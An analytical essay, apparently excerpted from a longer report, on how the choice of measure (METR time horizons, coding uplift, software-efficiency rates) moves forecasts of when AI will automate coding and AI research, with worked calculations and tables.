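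The original version of the forecast used METR's time horizons to estimate how capable an Automated Coder would have to be. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) shows how much the forecast date depended on them. Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the forecasters, cut his estimated doubling time from 5.5 months to four and the required 80% horizon from three years to one, and his median date for an Automated Coder moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. Eli Lifland cut his estimated doubling time to 4.5 months, and his median date moved from early 2032 to mid-2030.

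The formula for the wait shows which change mattered more. Opus 4.6's 80% horizon was about 70 minutes, and a working year is about 2,000 hours.

| Required 80% horizon | Doublings to go | Wait at 5.5 months per doubling | Wait at 4 months per doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 years | 12.3 | 68 months | 49 months |
| 1 year | 10.7 | 59 months | 43 months |

The longest and shortest waits differ by 25 months. The faster doubling time accounts for 16 to 19 of those months, depending on which number is changed first. The forecasters chose a faster doubling time partly because the trend in TH1.1 was steeper. METR's lower scores for GPT-4, a 2023 model, contributed to that steeper trend and so helped bring forward a forecast about 2028.

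#### The assumed steepening

Steady doubling every four months from Opus 4.6 would reach a one-year horizon in September 2029, over a year after Kokotajlo's median. The full model can get there sooner because AI speeds up research and horizons can grow faster than exponentially. In a simple version, each doubling takes q times as long as the one before, and n doublings take

wait = T × (1 − q^n)/(1 − q)

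| q | Wait for 10.7 doublings | Date |
|---|---|---|
| 1.05 | 55 months | September 2030 |
| 1.00 | 43 months | September 2029 |
| 0.95 | 34 months | December 2028 |
| 0.90 | 27 months | May 2028 |

If the first doubling takes T months and each later doubling takes q times as long as the one before, then for q below one the horizon becomes infinite after T/(1 − q) months. With T = 4 and q = 0.9, that is 40 months. This could make sense, because an AI that could do any task a person can would have no upper limit to its horizon. But past data barely constrain q, because at q = 0.95, five doublings would shorten the doubling time by 23%, which is less than the difference between METR's trends since 2023 and since 2024.

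The AI Futures Model relates the steepening to effective compute, which combines training compute and algorithmic efficiency, instead of calendar time. The forecast date is even more sensitive in this model. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) reports that this one parameter could move the Automated Coder's date from 2028 to 2049.

The evaluation protocol can also create or hide steepening. If a token cap limits newer models more each year, a trend that accelerates without the cap may look straight with it. A forecaster who changes the protocol should re-estimate q as well as the level and the doubling time.

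#### Replacing horizons with uplift

*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) acknowledges that nobody knows what time horizon an Automated Coder would need, or whether any finite horizon would be enough. By August 2026 the group had revised its model to combine forecasts based on time horizons, AI company revenue and coding uplift, which is how many times faster AI makes programmers. Each forecaster chose their own weights and put the most on uplift. This is close to weighting protocols by relevance, because a 20-fold uplift is more clearly connected to replacing programmers than a one-year horizon is.

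The simple version of the uplift forecast extends the quantity "uplift minus one":

wait = T × log2((required uplift − 1)/(current uplift − 1))

Kokotajlo's medians were a current uplift of 2, a required uplift of 20 and a doubling time of five months, which give a wait of 21 months. The current uplift is very uncertain. METR's trial suggests a lower bound of 1.04, and Anthropic staff reported an average of 4 in April. With the other two medians unchanged, those values give waits of 44 and 13 months.

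The survey also implies a shorter doubling time, about 3.5 months after correcting for Mythos Preview being above Anthropic's long-term trend. Using the survey's level and doubling time together gives a wait of nine months. The 13-month figure combines the survey's level with a slower growth rate, so it is another mixed pair.

According to the update, staff's tendency to exaggerate wouldn't affect the doubling time unless the bias was increasing. That is true if the bias multiplies uplift minus one, but a constant bias that multiplies uplift itself does change the doubling time. Reported uplift rose from 1.25 to 4 in seven months, so uplift minus one doubled about every two months. If both figures were 20% too high, the real doubling time would be only 1.2 months, because the corrected first value would be barely above one.

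Kokotajlo was struck that all three methods gave nearly the same date. But one person guessed the parameters for all three, and according to the update, the forecasters may have unconsciously favoured their existing views. Lifland moved the overall forecast later to allow for unknown flaws in the model. Brendan Halstead, the third forecaster, thought the model's 70% chance of an Automated Coder by January 2030 was overconfident and reduced it to 60%. These adjustments allow for errors that no set of parameters covers, though they don't show how much of the uncertainty comes from the measurements.

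### METR's simpler timelines model

Thomas Kwa of METR avoided time horizons altogether in the February 2026 model, which METR's *Progress Report* (2026) describes as a simplified version of the AI Futures Model. It has eight parameters instead of 33 and predicts when AI will be able to do more than 99% of AI research and development. The median date is in 2032. The share of tasks that AI can do is

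f = σ(v × (log(C × S) − log E))

where C is compute, S is software efficiency, and E is the effective compute at which AI can do half the tasks. The parameter v sets how quickly greater capability turns into automation. Software efficiency grows fivefold a year at the start of 2026, then changes as research gets more difficult and AI takes over more of it.

Kwa made several deliberately conservative assumptions, including no faster-than-exponential growth in horizons and no complete automation of research. The model still depends on protocol choices. The fivefold rate is an estimate of algorithmic progress that falls between the threefold rate from language-model loss and Ho's best guess of tenfold.

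A simplified calculation shows how much the assumed rate of software progress changes the forecast. It uses the midpoints of Kwa's ranges for v and for the current share of automated tasks, and assumes that compute grows 2.6-fold a year. If the growth rates of compute and software both stayed constant, going from 37.5% to 99% automation would take 7.1 years with threefold annual software progress, 5.7 years with fivefold and 4.5 years with tenfold.

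But these differences are partly an illusion. Suppose one measure shows efficiency growing fivefold a year and another shows tenfold growth for the same models. The second measure would also record a larger efficiency gain for each step in automation, so v would be smaller, cancelling part of the faster growth. Kwa's simulations fix the rate at fivefold and draw the other parameters independently. A forecaster who changed the rate would need to re-estimate v using the measure that produced the new rate.

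In Kwa's sensitivity analysis, the two parameters that change the forecast date most are v and how quickly software improvements become harder to find.

### The November 2026 forecasts

The AI Futures Project moved its forecast dates much earlier after METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) estimate that AI is making AI progress 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise be. Their most aggressive forecast from August had given less than a 4% chance of a speedup that large by November. They now expect a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027, unless there is a substantial deliberate slowdown. This is the point at which a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human team without AI.

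They calculated the date in several ways:

| Method | Predicted date |
|---|---|
| AI Futures Model, keeping only simulations with a 1.7-fold speed-up | February 2027 |
| Recent growth in research taste, the skill of choosing good experiments | July or September 2027 |
| Research uplift gained per point on the Epoch Capabilities Index | July or December 2027 |
| Share of Anthropic's research tasks at each level of automation | Late 2027 |
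| Labour uplift that staff report | Mid-2028 |

The range of about 16 months gives some idea of how much the choice of measure matters. It probably understates the uncertainty, because most of the methods depend on evidence from the same company.

The earliest date also depends on treating 1.7 as known. METR's range of 1.1 to 2.9 for Anthropic's capabilities index comes from different assumptions about task difficulty, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网 in *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026). If AI causes 80% of the excess over 1, its own contribution ranges from 1.08-fold to 2.5-fold.

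A 1.08-fold speed-up is consistent with the August model's predictions. A more complete analysis would weight each simulation by how well it fits the whole range of METR's estimates. Because the model gave 1.7 such a low probability, this weighting would favour the lower values and probably give a median later than February 2027. Adding one more condition, a 1.2-fold speed-up in May 2026, made the predictions later.

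Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, starts from the same estimate and infers how much faster researchers must be working. Software improvements are only one source of progress, so doubling overall progress through software alone requires them to come 2.5 to 3 times as fast. Finding those improvements takes both labour and computing for experiments. If the two matter equally, labour productivity has to rise by the square of that speedup. Allowing for uncertainty, Cotra estimates a four- to ninefold increase, then raises this to roughly tenfold because ideas get harder to find.

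Squaring magnifies any error in the index. If software normally supplies half of progress, doubling the pace requires a ninefold increase in labour productivity. METR's range of 1.1 to 2.9 times the normal pace requires an increase of between 1.4-fold and 23-fold. Anthropic staff have informally reported a 12-fold gain, which supports the higher figures, but self-reports have their own biases.

The shape of the curve after that is a separate uncertainty. *Updates from METR report* (Davidson, 2026) agrees that full automation of AI research is closer, but is less confident than the AI Futures Project that progress will then keep accelerating. Davidson argues that a twofold speed-up without faster growth in compute rules out the strictest theories of compute bottlenecks, but a bottleneck could still appear later. A different index could change the estimate of today's pace without settling whether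 progress will keep accelerating.

### When a level error costs only months

One objection to this work is that errors in the horizon's level have little effect on the forecast date when growth is rapid. If the horizon is wrong by a factor of two, the date shifts by one doubling time, which is 45 or 79 days on AISI's trends.

The objection is right about small errors in a fast-moving field. But faster growth shortens the whole wait, so the same error still changes it by the same proportion. Raising AISI's current horizon from two hours to 14 cuts the wait for a one-month horizon by 44%, whatever the doubling time. At 79 days per doubling, the wait falls from 504 days to 282, which is too short for anyone who needs a year to strengthen a network's defences.

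A difference in slope also shifts the forecast date more when the target is further away. From a starting horizon of 14 hours, a doubling time of 79 days instead of 45 delays a one-month horizon by 122 days and a horizon of one working year by 243 days.

The choice of target can affect the forecast date by changing both the number of doublings required and the time each one takes. Raising the required horizon from one year to three adds 1.6 doublings, which take less time when growth is fast. But choosing a different kind of work can also change the doubling time. In METR's 2025 comparison, driving horizons doubled only about every 20 months, so a twofold error in the measured horizon would move the date by about 20 months.
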